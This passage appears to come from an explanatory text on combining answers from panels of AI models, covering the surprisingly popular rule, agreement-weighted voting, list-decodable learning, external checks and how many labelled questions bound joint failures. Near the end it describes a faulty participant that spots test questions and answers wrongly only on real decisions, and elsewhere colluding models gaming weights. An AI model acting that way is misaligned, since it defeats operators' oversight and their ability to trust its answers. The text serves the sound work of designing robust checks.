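- Someone who leans towards "yes" gives "no" a 40 per cent chance, and predicts 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22 per cent.

If four of the ten say no, the average prediction for the share of "no" answers is 26.8 per cent. The actual share is 40 per cent, so the rule selects "no" even though most people said yes. The rule works because every prediction is a weighted average of 40 and 10 per cent, and so cannot exceed 40 per cent.

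MIT News reports that the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting in human groups, on topics including state capitals, general knowledge and medical diagnoses. It can be used on a single question without any record of past answers.

The method needs at least some people whose answers reflect the truth. If a shared error affects everyone equally and nobody is aware of it, the correct answer will not be surprisingly popular. People must also report their predictions honestly. If two of the six people who said yes keep their votes but falsely predict that everyone will say no, the average predicted share of "no" answers rises to 42.4 per cent, and the rule selects "yes" instead of "no". Using the median prediction, 34 per cent, would stop this particular attack.

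#### Predictions inferred from past answers

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapt the surprisingly popular rule to language models without asking the models to predict each other's answers. Instead, they use many unlabelled questions to estimate how likely one model is to give a particular answer, given another model's answer. Their main theory assumes that models err independently once the correct answer is fixed, and that none does worse than chance. Under these assumptions, the surprisingly popular rule gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. They therefore invert the rule, using the predictions that would follow if each model had given a different answer.

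With two possible answers, both rules reduce to weighted votes. The original rule weights each model by how often it disagrees with the others, and the inverse rule by how often it agrees with them. If errors are independent, a model that agrees with the others more often is probably more accurate, so the inverse rule makes sense.

If models share errors, the inverse rule can give the most weight to the wrong ones. Suppose five models are each right 80 per cent of the time, but three are copies and always agree. On average, a copy agrees with the other models 84 per cent of the time and an independent model does so 68 per cent of the time, so the inverse rule gives the copies more weight. When both independent models disagree with the copies, the independent models are right 80 per cent of the time. The original rule picks their answer, but the inverse rule picks the copies' answer. Colluding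 attackers could also raise their weight under the inverse rule by agreeing with one another.

Ai and colleagues also weight models by accuracy. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy x is log(x/(1 − x)). A model that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore gets more than five times the weight of one that is right 60 per cent of the time. They estimate these accuracies without labels, again from agreement between the models' answers, so copies can appear more accurate than they are.

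In their tests, four models from different families came close enough to the assumptions for the methods to help:

| Data | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated accuracy weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (dropout from a maternal health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

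The methods also beat majority voting with eight models, two from each family. A harder test used only the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17.2 per cent of these, the inverse rule 18.7 per cent and the accuracy weights 24.8 per cent, so even the best method got about three quarters wrong.

### Returning several candidate answers

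If most of the reports may share an error, an aggregation rule can return a short list of candidates instead of a single answer. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study this approach, called list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. An algorithm succeeds if it returns at most m candidates and at least one is within ε of the correct value.

Suppose twelve models score an answer, with six scores near 7, four near 5 and two near 2. An operator who believes that at least a third of the models avoid any shared error should look for groups of at least four similar scores, which makes 7 and 5 the candidates. Twelve scores can form at most three separate groups of this size, so an attacker cannot make the list of candidates arbitrarily long. To add a false candidate, the attacker needs four reports, or fewer if some honest models make the same mistake. Lowering the required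 share to a sixth would protect smaller correct minorities, but would also add 2 to the list.

When reports are vectors, the groups may overlap and be harder to separate. Charikar and colleagues use the fact that bad reports close to the good ones do little harm, while distant ones form their own clusters. If a fraction α ≤ 1/2 of the reports is good, and the variance of the good reports in any direction is at most σ², they can estimate the mean to within σ/√α, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The theory assumes that the good reports are independent draws from the distribution of interest, so the models on a panel that avoid the shared error must be right on average.

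A small amount of trusted data can then identify the correct candidate. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of m, the number of candidates. Suppose, for example, that a wrong candidate passes each independent check with probability at most one half. With eight candidates, ten checks leave less than a 1 per cent chance that any wrong one passes them all. With 1,000 candidates, 17 checks keep that chance below 1 per cent.

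This applies when a candidate makes predictions about many cases, as a set of model parameters does. If the candidates are two scores for the same answer, the operator has to check that answer.

### Evidence from outside the panel

Some tasks come with a way to check answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues contrast questions of fact, where polling did not reliably help, with mathematics and code, where a program can filter out wrong candidates. In those fields, one correct answer among many wrong ones can be enough.

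A check can catch errors only in what it tests. Nogueira and colleagues used human-written solutions to produce the expected outputs for their tests, then measured how well the tests detected small faults deliberately introduced into working programs. The tests caught 86 per cent on average, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem expresses what the user meant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same point about specifications, since a panel of any size still judges a program against a specification that the panel did not write.

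For other tasks, the operator may need a physical measurement or a human expert. These sources can be wrong too, but they are useful if their errors have different causes from the panel's. If the models write the tests or supply the expert's background reading, their shared error can affect the check. An attacker who knows the tests can design a wrong answer that passes them, so keeping some tests secret is safer.

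Operators need to have people check a random sample of unanimous answers, as well as questions on which the models disagree. If they checked only the disagreements to save money, they would never find a mistake on which all the models agree.

#### How many labelled questions are enough

Measuring shared error requires labelled data, because no number of unlabelled reports is enough to distinguish a common mistake from a real difference in quality. Kim and colleagues recommend using trusted answers to calibrate each judge separately for each model it evaluates, since a judge's leniency depends on which mistakes it shares with that model.

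If a panel has no joint failures on N random questions, the 95 per cent upper limit on its joint failure rate is 3/N. The limit rises to 4.7/N with one joint failure, 6.3/N with two and 17/N with ten. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, an operator can test 3,000 questions and allow no joint failures, or test 17,000 and allow up to ten. These limits hold only if the operator fixes the number of questions in advance, because stopping when the results look good would make them too low.

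The larger test is worth considering because good panels often fail the smaller one. A panel with a true joint failure rate of one in 2,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of no joint failures on 3,000 questions, but about a 76 per cent chance of at most ten on 17,000. When estimating the rate itself rather than an upper limit, the relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of joint failures observed. An error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 joint failures, or about 100,000 labelled questions if the rate is one in 1,000.

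Testing only hard questions can reduce the number of test questions needed. If all joint failures occur on a recognizable set of hard questions that makes up 5 per cent of the total, an overall joint failure rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to 2 per cent on that set, and 150 hard questions without a joint failure are enough to support that bound. But the operator has to justify the assumption that joint failures never occur on other questions, and testing that assumption takes thousands of ordinary questions.

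When a panel's calibration expires or a model changes, He and Yu would refer decisions to people or apply a stricter threshold until new tests are complete. The labelled questions should look like ordinary work. Otherwise a faulty participant can recognize them, answer them correctly and give wrong answers only on real decisions.
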